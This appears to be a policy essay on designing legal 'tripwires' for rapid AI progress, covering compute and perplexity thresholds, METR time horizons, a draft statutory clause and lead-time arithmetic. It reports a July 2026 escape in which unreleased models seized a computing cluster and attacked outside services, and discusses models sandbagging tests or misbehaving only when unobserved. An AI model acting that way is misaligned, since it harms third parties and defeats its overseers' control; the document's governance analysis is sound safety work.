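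Some changes appear only in how people use AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic published its own figures and plans to let outside evaluators check them. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for revising forecasts: AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that has "substantially automated" more than half of AI research. A certifier could test for the first, but the second is harder to apply because half of AI research could mean half of the hours, tasks, code or discoveries, and a company could choose whichever gave the lowest figure.

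Experts can consider evidence that a law's drafters did not anticipate, but their judgement has the worst record of any indicator so far. Most experts in the 2025 biosecurity survey predicted that AI would match top virologists years later than it did. Expert judgement is probably most useful for interpreting the other indicators when they conflict.

None of the six is good enough alone, and Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals. A law could combine them in stages. Compute, which can be measured early and inexpensively, would determine which models must be tested. The test results would determine which models need a trial, and the trial would determine whether the tripwire had been crossed.

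### Limit evaluations and the tests below them

The last stage is a limit evaluation, which Karnofsky restricts to tests that people could in principle run within about a year. For software vulnerabilities, evaluators could give professional vulnerability researchers early access to a model and see whether they find many more flaws. For advanced weapons, he cites the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. An AI version would ask people of moderate expertise to attempt, with a model's help, a safe task that normally takes top experts.

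A model that passes a limit evaluation might still fail to cause harm in the real world. But no harder test would be available to find out, so Karnofsky argues that people should assume a strong possibility that the capability exists and act accordingly. This makes a limit evaluation a good trigger condition, because if the law counts a pass as crossing the tripwire, the company cannot keep delaying by asking for another study.

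Evaluators can then design cheaper tests for abilities that a model needs in order to pass the limit evaluation, such as spotting why a laboratory procedure failed. If the model lacks one of these abilities, they can skip the expensive trial.

Suppose that evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. They give it a cheap test, which a model with the capability would fail only 5% of the time and a model without it would fail half the time. A failure reduces the chance to

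(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

while a pass raises it only to about 32%. A failure comes close to settling the question, and a pass means that someone has to run a harder test.

This depends on the 5%, and so on the testers' skill. If clumsy testing made a capable model fail half the time, as often as an incapable one, a failure would leave the chance at 20% and the test would be worthless. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes such a mistake. In one test, the model GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. When another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. The paper concludes that evaluations can establish a minimum for what a model can do, but never a maximum.

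That conclusion is logically right, but a law does not need certainty. To rule out misuse, testers only have to be better than the likely attackers at getting dangerous work out of a model, and they can have advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of the model that do not refuse. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, though they doubt that evaluators in 2024 were good enough. Their argument is much stronger for AI that acts on its own, because such a system might use abilities that no tester had found. They also warn that the easier skills might appear at the same time as the dangerous one, in which case tests for the easier skills would give no warning. A statute should therefore say how much effort testers must make before their failure to find a dangerous ability counts as evidence that the model lacks it, and should require a new test whenever a developer substantially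 improves the model or the tools around it.

### When a proxy stops working

Even a well-chosen indicator is a proxy, something lawmakers regulate because they cannot regulate what they care about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the legal research institute LawAI, examines how such rules fail when the proxy no longer matches the rule's purpose closely enough. It accepts that proxies are often worthwhile. A speed limit of 55 is easier to follow and enforce than an order to "drive safely", even though some people drive safely at 60 and others drive dangerously at 50.

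A rule can cover too little or too much. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, which the treaty did not forbid. In 2011 Nevada passed a law on driverless cars whose definition accidentally included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the state had to repeal and replace the law.

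The closest precedent for AI is the American export control on supercomputers, which the government defined by their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second. The limit was 195 in 1991. As ordinary computers improved, officials raised it to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, and then three times in 2000, to reach 85,000. By then, anyone could link cheap computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on single machines could work. The government nevertheless kept the measure until 2006.

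Current AI laws use a similar proxy. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. SB 53, the transparency law that California passed in 2025, covers models above 10^26, including the compute used in later fine-tuning. Both thresholds will become outdated. As computing power gets cheaper, more developers will exceed them with models that are no longer remarkable. As methods improve, developers will also be able to build dangerous models without exceeding them. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* notes that the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, which is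 well below SB 53's threshold and just above the EU's.

According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and lets the European Commission change the threshold, whereas SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. The European approach keeps up better with advances in AI. But because some model is always the most advanced, the comparison can only show whom to watch, not whether a danger has arrived.

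A compute threshold should serve as an indicator of risk, not as an end in itself. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends this approach, with a way to update the figure. A LawAI commentary also prefers compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the size of the developer. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance* objects that small models in sensitive settings can do more harm than large ones in a laboratory. This is true of bias or disinformation, which need ordinary law, but it is a weaker objection to a tripwire for catastrophes. The article also raises a more relevant concern, that companies might respond to a compute threshold by building leaner but less transparent models or by moving their computers abroad.

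After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia quickly modified its chips to fall within the rules and kept selling them there. The Commerce Department took a year to close the gap. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends using fewer proxies where possible, stating a rule's purpose in its text, reviewing it often and letting agencies update it quickly. Stating the purpose takes the least effort and may help most in court, because a judge who knows what a threshold is for can reject an interpretation that defeats that purpose.

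### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different proxy. A language model's first stage of training, called pretraining, teaches it to predict text. *Perplexity* measures how well it does so. If the model assigns probability *p*₁ to the first word of a text, *p*₂ to the second and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. (In practice, models predict fragments of words.) A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. Lower is better.

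In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argued that better prediction underlies most advances in AI. He proposed that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called for agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up. They suggested Pachocki's measure as the yardstick.

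The measure picked up an acceleration that a compute threshold could easily have missed. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed set of text from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes someone at METR who considers perplexity a much better measure than compute alone, because much of the acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

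Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards reinforcement learning. In this second stage of training, a model learns by trial and error to solve problems and write code. Perplexity, as OpenAI proposes to measure it, does not capture this stage at all. A comparison in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) supports Kaplan. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining results, so a tripwire based on perplexity would not have distinguished between them, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

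Pachocki had already admitted that perplexity ignores advances outside pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list three other problems he named: perplexity is hard to compare between companies, it does not correspond to particular dangers, and nobody knows how low it can go. They add that companies could game it, since a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so seem weaker than it was. They still think a limit on perplexity would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing AI down.

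Kaplan seems to be right about perplexity as the only limit, though Pachocki did not propose that. Legislation could use perplexity instead of compute, or alongside it, to decide which models need testing. The regulator would have to keep its own secret text for the measurements, because OpenAI's use private code that its rivals cannot see. Even then, a low perplexity would not show whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

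### Incidents and the July 2026 escape

All the indicators so far require someone to measure a model. Incidents are events that happen anyway, and a law can require companies to report them. In its July version, which Trahan has since revised, the FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and any one of them is enough. Three require no harm:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights;
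- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this;
- the developer loses control of a model.

The fourth requires actual harm. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident to the Commerce Department.

The bill appeared just as the escape of OpenAI's unreleased models became public. The models had taken over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face published its account five days before OpenAI did.

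It is unclear whether the definition would have covered this. The part about weights would apply only if the models or someone else gained access to weights, which taking over a cluster does not prove. The part about deception may not apply either, because breaking through a technical barrier does not necessarily deceive anyone, and OpenAI could argue that the exception for tests applied. Loss of control fits best, since the models were running where their developer had not allowed them to run. But the July text does not clearly define "loss of control", and a company could claim it had kept control because it could have shut the models down at any time. The drafters could remove the doubt by stating that a model is out of control whenever it acts outside the environment its developer has confined it to, however briefly.

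With that change, the government would have learned of the escape sooner. OpenAI must have known about it by the time Hugging Face published, so its report would have been due at least two days before its public account. The definition also covers models a company uses only internally, which matters because the models involved had not been released.

An incident of this kind is a better trigger than a catastrophe because it can come before serious harm, though it still comes later than a test result. But requiring developers to report every escape gives them a reason to train their models not to attempt any. That training might remove the tendency, or it might teach the models to try only when nobody is watching. The number of reports would fall in both cases, so a lack of incidents is poor evidence of safety. Lawmakers should let an incident trigger a response but should never require an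 incident before acting on other evidence.

### Drafting a clause

The phrase "AI that dramatically accelerates AI research" includes no number for "dramatically", no starting point for the acceleration and no way to measure research. It also leaves open whether a model that a company keeps to itself would count. Two certifiers with the same evidence could easily disagree.

The most important choice is which quantity to measure. Since February 2026, OpenAI's models have improved seven times as fast as before when measured by log-perplexity. METR's study of Anthropic found that models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks. These figures come from different companies, but a large part of the gap is probably due to the measures. If the threshold were three times the old pace, we would be well past it on the first measure but would not have reached it on the second.

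The baseline needs a fixed date. Suppose the pace of progress rises by 40% every year. If the baseline is always the previous year, the ratio stays at 1.4 and never triggers anything. If the baseline is a fixed year, the ratio reaches 3.8 after four years. Karnofsky's baseline of 2022–2024 will seem old, but it has the advantage of being fixed.

Companies will also try to arrange their work so that the wording doesn't cover it. Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced this problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, when they tried to define which uses of compute improve AI capabilities. They wanted a definition that would still work if companies renamed or rearranged their activities, and that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way. The simplest definition that met these requirements counted everything an AI company does. They preferred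 a narrower one, partly so that companies could still spend compute on safety, but they would rather include too much than too little. A tripwire can avoid the question of which work counts as research by measuring the resulting models.

A usable clause might read as follows. The letter *N* stands for the level, which depends on how long the response takes to prepare.

> 1. This section is intended to identify when AI is speeding up AI development so much that safeguards may not keep pace. Courts and the Certifier shall interpret it accordingly.
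>
> 2. A developer crosses the tripwire when the Certifier finds that, over any six months, the research time horizon of its best covered models doubled at least *N* times as fast as that of leading models released from 2022 to 2024.
>
> 3. "Research time horizon" means the length of AI research task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would take.
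>
> 4. The Certifier shall use unpublished tasks, versions of the model that do not refuse, the best available tools, and a budget for each task no smaller than the cost of a skilled person's work.
>
> 5. "Covered model" means any model, or group of models working together, trained with more than 10^26 operations in total, and any model that a developer derives from one, whether or not the developer has released it. The Certifier may lower this figure.
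>
> 6. The Certifier shall consider test results, the developer's complete records of computing power, staff and AI use, and employees' statements. If the models complete most of the longest available tasks, or the developer withholds a model or a record, the Certifier shall presume that the developer has crossed the tripwire.
>
> 7. A developer may rebut a finding or presumption by showing that AI did not cause most of the acceleration.

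The last paragraph of the clause puts the burden of proving causation on the company, which has the evidence. A burst of spending on computers could also speed up progress, and a certifier would find it hard to prove what share was due to AI. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to reach a tentative estimate. Paragraph 6 requires complete records because of Anthropic's redactions, which the company said were meant to keep useful information from other AI developers. A certifier could see such material in confidence.

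The presumption about the longest tasks applies Karnofsky's reasoning on limit evaluations. Once models complete the hardest tasks available, the certifier can no longer measure how fast they are improving. Without the presumption, the tripwire would stop working just when it was needed.

The clause still has weaknesses. At the current rate, six months contains fewer than two doublings, so the estimate will be noisy. A longer period would give a steadier estimate but a later warning. The models of 2022 could do only very short tasks, and it isn't obvious that going from two minutes to four is the same kind of progress as going from 30 hours to 60. A company could also use faster research to make its models cheaper instead of more capable, and that wouldn't trigger the clause. A second condition could cover this case, based on how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed score is falling.

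## Setting the level early enough to leave time to act

The draft clause left its level, *N*, blank. A tripwire that gives 18 months' warning is little use if the response takes 24. The calculation is easiest to follow with a simpler tripwire than the clause's, one that a model crosses when its time horizon reaches a fixed number of hours.

### Counting back from the danger

Suppose that the danger begins when the indicator reaches a level *D*, that the indicator doubles every *d* months, and that the response takes *L* months from the crossing until it takes effect. (In earlier formulas *D* and *L* stood for amounts of harm. Here they are a level and a length of time.) The indicator doubles *L*/*d* times while people prepare the response. If the tripwire sits at *T*, the indicator will have reached *T* × 2^(*L*/*d*) by the time the response takes effect, and that must not exceed *D*. So

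*T* ≤ *D* / 2^(*L*/*d*)

Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026. At that rate, if we assume for illustration that the danger begins at 1,000 hours (about half a year of full-time work), a 24-month response allows 6.7 doublings, a factor of about 100, so the tripwire must be set near 10 hours. An 18-month response allows five doublings and needs a tripwire near 31 hours. If the legislature has already passed the law and needs only 3 months to put it into effect, the tripwire can be set near 560 hours.

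Public models are already past 10 hours, reaching up to 27 on METR's newer tasks. If the trend holds, they will pass 31 hours within about a month of METR's report and reach 1,000 hours about 19 months after it. A legislature that started a 24-month response on the day of the report would be about five months late for the 1,000-hour level, and models would by then have reached about 2,700 hours.

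*L* has to include the wait for the next test. If evaluators test only every six months, a model could cross the line just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. Allowing for those six months would lower the tripwire by a further factor of three.

The doubling time changes. METR (2026) put the long-run figure at 196 days. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The table gives the highest safe tripwire for three doubling times, still assuming danger at 1,000 hours.

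| Response takes | Doubling every 7 months (long-run pace) | Every 4.4 months (2025) | Every 3.6 months (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 93 hours | 23 hours | 10 hours |
| 18 months | 170 hours | 59 hours | 31 hours |
| 3 months | 740 hours | 620 hours | 560 hours |

The timing of a slow response depends heavily on the forecast. If lawmakers trusted the long-run pace, they would put the 24-month tripwire at 93 hours. At the current pace, models would then reach the danger level about 12 months after the crossing, halfway through the response. With a 3-month response, the same mistake would make the response only about six weeks late. Passing the law in advance makes the timing much less sensitive to forecasts that nobody can make well, which is a strong reason to do it.

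Even specialists struggle with these forecasts. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that growth, then about tenfold a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she guessed in January that the best model would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March one model had reached about 12 hours, up from about five, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

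If AI speeds up its own development, the pace will probably increase during the response, which is a further reason to assume a short doubling time for automated AI research. With a doubling time of 2.5 months, the 18-month tripwire would have to be set just below 7 hours.

The 1,000-hour danger level is a guess, but a wrong guess would not shift the date by much. At the current pace, models would reach 300 hours in about 12 months, 1,000 hours in about 19 and 3,000 hours in about 25. Lawmakers whose estimates of the danger level differ by a factor of ten would therefore disagree by only about a year on when models will reach it.

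Flood engineers already work backwards in this way. The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which protects London from tidal floods, starts from the water level at which a defence would no longer be good enough. Planners estimate when the water will reach that level, then subtract the time it takes to choose, approve and build something better to get the latest date for a decision. They expect the Thames Barrier to protect London until about 2070, and they intend to choose what comes after it by 2040. The agency keeps measuring and moves the dates if necessary. In 2023 it brought forward the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

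The engineers have two advantages over anyone who sets an AI tripwire. They know roughly how much water a wall can hold back, and the sea rises slowly enough for them to review the plan every few years. At the current pace, AI time horizons would double more than 16 times in five years, so an AI tripwire needs a review at least once a year, and sooner if the doubling time changes.

### What a time horizon measures

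The hours in a time horizon are hours of human work, not the time that an AI model can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

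ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people *t* hours, and METR chooses *a* and *b* to match the model's record. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*) hours.

This figure averages very uneven results. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model might therefore be able to do a particular dangerous task reliably long before its time horizon reached that task's length.

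The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and a computer can score them. Most real work is messier, and METR found that models do worse on messier tasks. The people who set the times also start each task without background knowledge, much like a new employee, so someone who knows the project well might finish a two-hour task much faster.

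Models are also weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so easily use reinforcement learning. The 3.6-month doubling time may not apply to choosing what to research, which fully automated AI research would require.

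Naam (2026) goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing extrapolations of METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and he finds the gap is growing. He mainly criticizes the extrapolations, which estimate time horizons from another capability index, and he has little data from Anthropic.

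For a tripwire, the growth of the gap Naam describes matters much more than its size. If the gap is growing, real abilities double more slowly than benchmark results, so the tripwire would go off too early and the response would cost more than it needed to. A constant gap would hardly matter, because a legislature could express both the danger level and the tripwire in METR's hours, and the ratio between those hours and real work would cancel out.

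The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) also checked the measure in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysing METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but they found that multiplying the time horizon by the same factor does not always represent the same gain in ability. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

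This affects the clause in the previous section, which compares today's pace with that of 2022–2024. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, so models of that period were passing through the easy range. Their time horizons probably grew faster than their real abilities, which makes the baseline too fast and the tripwire harder to cross. Even so, if time horizons doubled about every seven months then, they now double almost twice as fast, so an *N* of 2 would give lawmakers almost no warning.

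Measurements are least reliable for the most capable models. METR has few very long tasks, and it often has to estimate how long they would take people instead of timing anyone. In May 2026 it warned that figures above 16 hours from its older set of tasks were unreliable. Cotra reports that the estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, that range covers 13 months of progress. With a tripwire at either 10 or 31 hours, a certifier could not have been sure whether the model had crossed it.

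The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a plausible systematic error could make the time horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months at the current pace. A legislature could guard against this by dividing the tripwire by 2.3, which would lower the 18-month level from 31 hours to about 14.

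### False alarms and misses

Setting a tripwire early makes false alarms more likely. A model at 10 hours is still at one hundredth of the assumed danger level, and progress might stall before any model reaches that level. Lawmakers therefore need to decide how sure the certifier must be.

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, given all the evidence at the time. Let *C* be the cost of a false alarm and *H* the loss that acting would avert if the danger is real, after subtracting the cost of the response. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. Acting is worthwhile when

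*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If safeguards would cost $10 billion in a false alarm and avert a loss of $90 billion in a real one, they are worthwhile when the probability that the alarm is real exceeds 10%. If a halt would avert the same loss but cost $60 billion in a false alarm, that probability has to exceed 40%. Requiring proof before acting makes sense only when a false alarm would cost far more than failing to respond to a real one.

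When measurements are uncertain, a statute could use the same formula and count a tripwire as crossed when the probability that the time horizon exceeds the level is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*). With the safeguards in this example, a 10% chance would be enough, so the certifier would look at the upper end of the estimate instead of the middle.

Reaching even 10% can be difficult when the danger is rare. Suppose that 1% of models have a dangerous capability, and that a test detects 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 models, the test would flag 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 95 of the 590 flagged models, or 16%, would be dangerous. A 16% chance of danger would justify the safeguards but not the halt.

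If a model failed both this test and a second independent one with the same error rates, the probability would rise to about 78%, which is enough for either response. This figure holds only if the tests are independent. If both used the same badly designed tasks, the second would mostly repeat the first one's mistakes.

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely still. If evaluators run 24 independent tests, such as one a month for two years, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

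1 − 0.95^24 ≈ 71%

Lawmakers who plan to test every month should expect a false alarm and decide beforehand what happens after one. The simplest precaution is to confirm each alarm with a second independent test. This reduces the chance of a confirmed false alarm over the two years to about 6%. But it also lowers the chance of catching a dangerous model in any one round from 95% to 90%, and it delays the response. At the current pace, the tripwire must be set about 18% lower for each month of delay.

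Misses are usually temporary. If a monthly test misses a dangerous model by chance, the next one will probably catch it or its more capable successor, so the miss delays detection by a month. The serious misses are those that repeat, because the model underperforms on purpose or because nobody has written a test for what it can do. Testing more often doesn't help with either problem.

### Several levels instead of one

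A single tripwire cannot give enough warning and also justify a halt. Crossing one set low enough to leave two years for action is weak evidence of danger, while one set high enough to make danger likely leaves little time. Legislators can instead set several levels, with light responses at the low ones and burdensome responses only at the high ones.

The example in the table again assumes danger at 1,000 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. The responses and the time allowed for each are only illustrative.

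| Time horizon | Time before danger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 24 months | Evaluators test each developer's best models every month, including unreleased ones |
| 31 hours | 18 months | The legislature starts work on any legal powers still missing |
| 100 hours | 12 months | Developers begin installing much stronger security for model weights |
| 560 hours | 3 months | Developers prepare to stop training more capable models until they meet safety requirements |

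With public models at up to 27 hours, monthly testing would already be in force, and the legislature would be about to start work.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a "significant buffer" between the capabilities that staff must report and those that lead to a pause. The paper is about a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches people at every kind of thinking, but its reasons apply to companies too. New abilities can surprise a model's own developers, and a model can do harm during training or internal use, before anyone outside has seen it.

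She doesn't say how large the buffer should be, but the lead-time formula gives a figure. At the current pace, each year between reporting and halting requires a tenfold difference in level, so the 21 months between the first and last levels in the table require a 56-fold difference.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants staff to report at regular intervals, whenever a listed capability appears, and whenever a model's *effective compute* (training compute adjusted for improvements in method) grows by a set amount. When she wrote, OpenAI's framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Tests tied to effective compute, unlike those on a fixed schedule, become more frequent when progress speeds up.

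The lower levels don't have to use the same indicator as the higher ones. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, proposes in *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) basing warnings on skills that a model must have before it can do something dangerous. Its example is scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Developers would report each precursor skill to a government AI institute as soon as they found it, before releasing the model. The institutes would then warn one another and protect the information more strictly as models came closer to a red line.

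METR's results suggest a precursor for automated AI research. No model can run a research programme alone until it can judge which experiments are worth doing. METR's staff have so far rejected every evaluation that a model designed, which suggests that models still lack this skill. The first time staff decide to use a model's evaluation would be a good reason for extra testing, although it would be far from proof that AI could replace them.

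A precursor is necessary for the danger but not sufficient, so crossing one should lead only to a response that imposes little burden. Apollo suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should lead developers' early work to agree on precursors. In legislation, the certifier should make the final decision on precursors, since companies would otherwise choose the conditions that lead to their own regulation.

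Several levels can still fail when all of them depend on a slow indicator, as American banking shows. CLMR's *Government Accountability Office Reports On Prompt Corrective Action Framework* explains that since 1991 Congress has required federal regulators to take "prompt corrective action" when a bank is short of capital, to limit losses to the deposit insurance fund. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors are affected. Regulators sort banks into five categories. An undercapitalised bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital. The restrictions tighten as capital falls further, and once a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators must normally take it over within 90 days.

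This design has most of what a tripwire law needs: clear numbers, escalating responses and officials with a duty to act. But it did not prevent large losses to the insurance fund in the crisis that began in 2008. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed it in 2011 and found that capital can lag behind other signs of trouble. Loans go bad and earnings fall before a bank's reported capital does, so many banks were beyond rescue by the time their capital fell far enough to trigger action. Regulators said the system still helped them close failing banks in an orderly way. One of the three options the office gave for improving the system was to add a trigger based on something other than capital.

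AI time horizons have a similar lag, because METR's regular figures cover public models and developers have more capable ones they haven't released. If the published figure is three months behind the best internal model, those three months should be added to *L*, which lowers the 18-month tripwire from 31 hours to about 18 hours. Testing unreleased models would remove most of this lag. A trigger based on precursor skills could also give earlier warning, as an earnings trigger might have done for banks.

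### A response that gets harder with time

The formula assumes that a response will work as well in two years as it would today. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He considers a strong response, in which states would ban training above a compute limit, gather AI chips in monitored data centres and let rival states check compliance.

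Barnett lists 15 developments that could undermine such a regime. He rates five, including better training methods, as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. By various estimates, better training methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the fastest rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would need only about 3 × 10^22 by the end of a 24-month response.

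The most important change would be the creation of a dangerous model. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but a few chips can run it afterwards. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Once the model existed, governments would have to monitor small clusters as well as large data centres, and they might be unable to stop people from using it if someone stole or published the weights.

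*D* should therefore be the level at which the planned response stops working, if that is lower than the level at which the danger begins. If AI could do much of the work of AI researchers at 300 hours, and a ban on large training runs would no longer work from that point, the 18-month tripwire would fall from 31 hours to about 9, which public models have already passed. Barnett similarly wants governments to be ready to restrain development before AI can automate AI research, well before any model could cause a catastrophe directly.

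He also says that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, so he recommends acting early instead of waiting for clearer signals. This is a serious objection to relying on tripwires alone, especially for a halt, which needs control over chips and cooperation between states. The objection is weaker for responses such as safety tests or liability for harm, which Barnett accepts do not need the same monitoring.

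Restraint may get harder as companies gain political influence and people come to depend on AI, but Barnett notes that job losses and misuse could turn the public against further development. His ratings are judgements, and he does not estimate how quickly the time to act is running out.

Some of his proposals would keep a halt possible without starting one. He suggests that governments locate existing stocks of AI chips, pay for research on monitoring them and require developers to report capabilities and incidents. He expects the costs to be relatively small. That seems plausible for these measures but less clear for his proposal to limit direct sales of chips to small buyers, who would have to rent computing power from large data centres instead. Lawmakers could include a register of large chip stocks in the tripwire law and bring that part into force at once, because officials could not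 enforce a later order to stop training if they could not find the computers.

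## Monitoring the tripwires and certifying that one has been crossed

A few companies hold most of the evidence about a tripwire. A statute has to specify how the state gets that evidence, who decides whether the tripwire has been crossed, and how sure the decision-maker must be.

### Where the information comes from

Developers test their models before anyone else, including models they never release, but they are judging their own products. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests.

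Companies can also miss their own failures for a long time. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's next report disclosed that a classifier, a filter for dangerous content, had an eleven-month gap that the company hadn't noticed earlier.

Government institutes have no product to sell and can handle secrets. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a proposal to divide the testing. Accredited private auditors would run routine tests, which require only the access a customer has. Public bodies with security clearance would test for critical risks, which may require access to the model's weights and permission to retrain it. The British and American institutes have tested models together, including OpenAI's o1, but such testing has mostly depended on developers' consent.

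Independent auditors depend on consent too, and their terms vary widely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it redacted nothing. METR saw much more for its longer study of Anthropic's research speed, but Lorica notes that it still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. METR had better terms for an industry-wide study, which Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* summarises. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but had no control over its conclusions.

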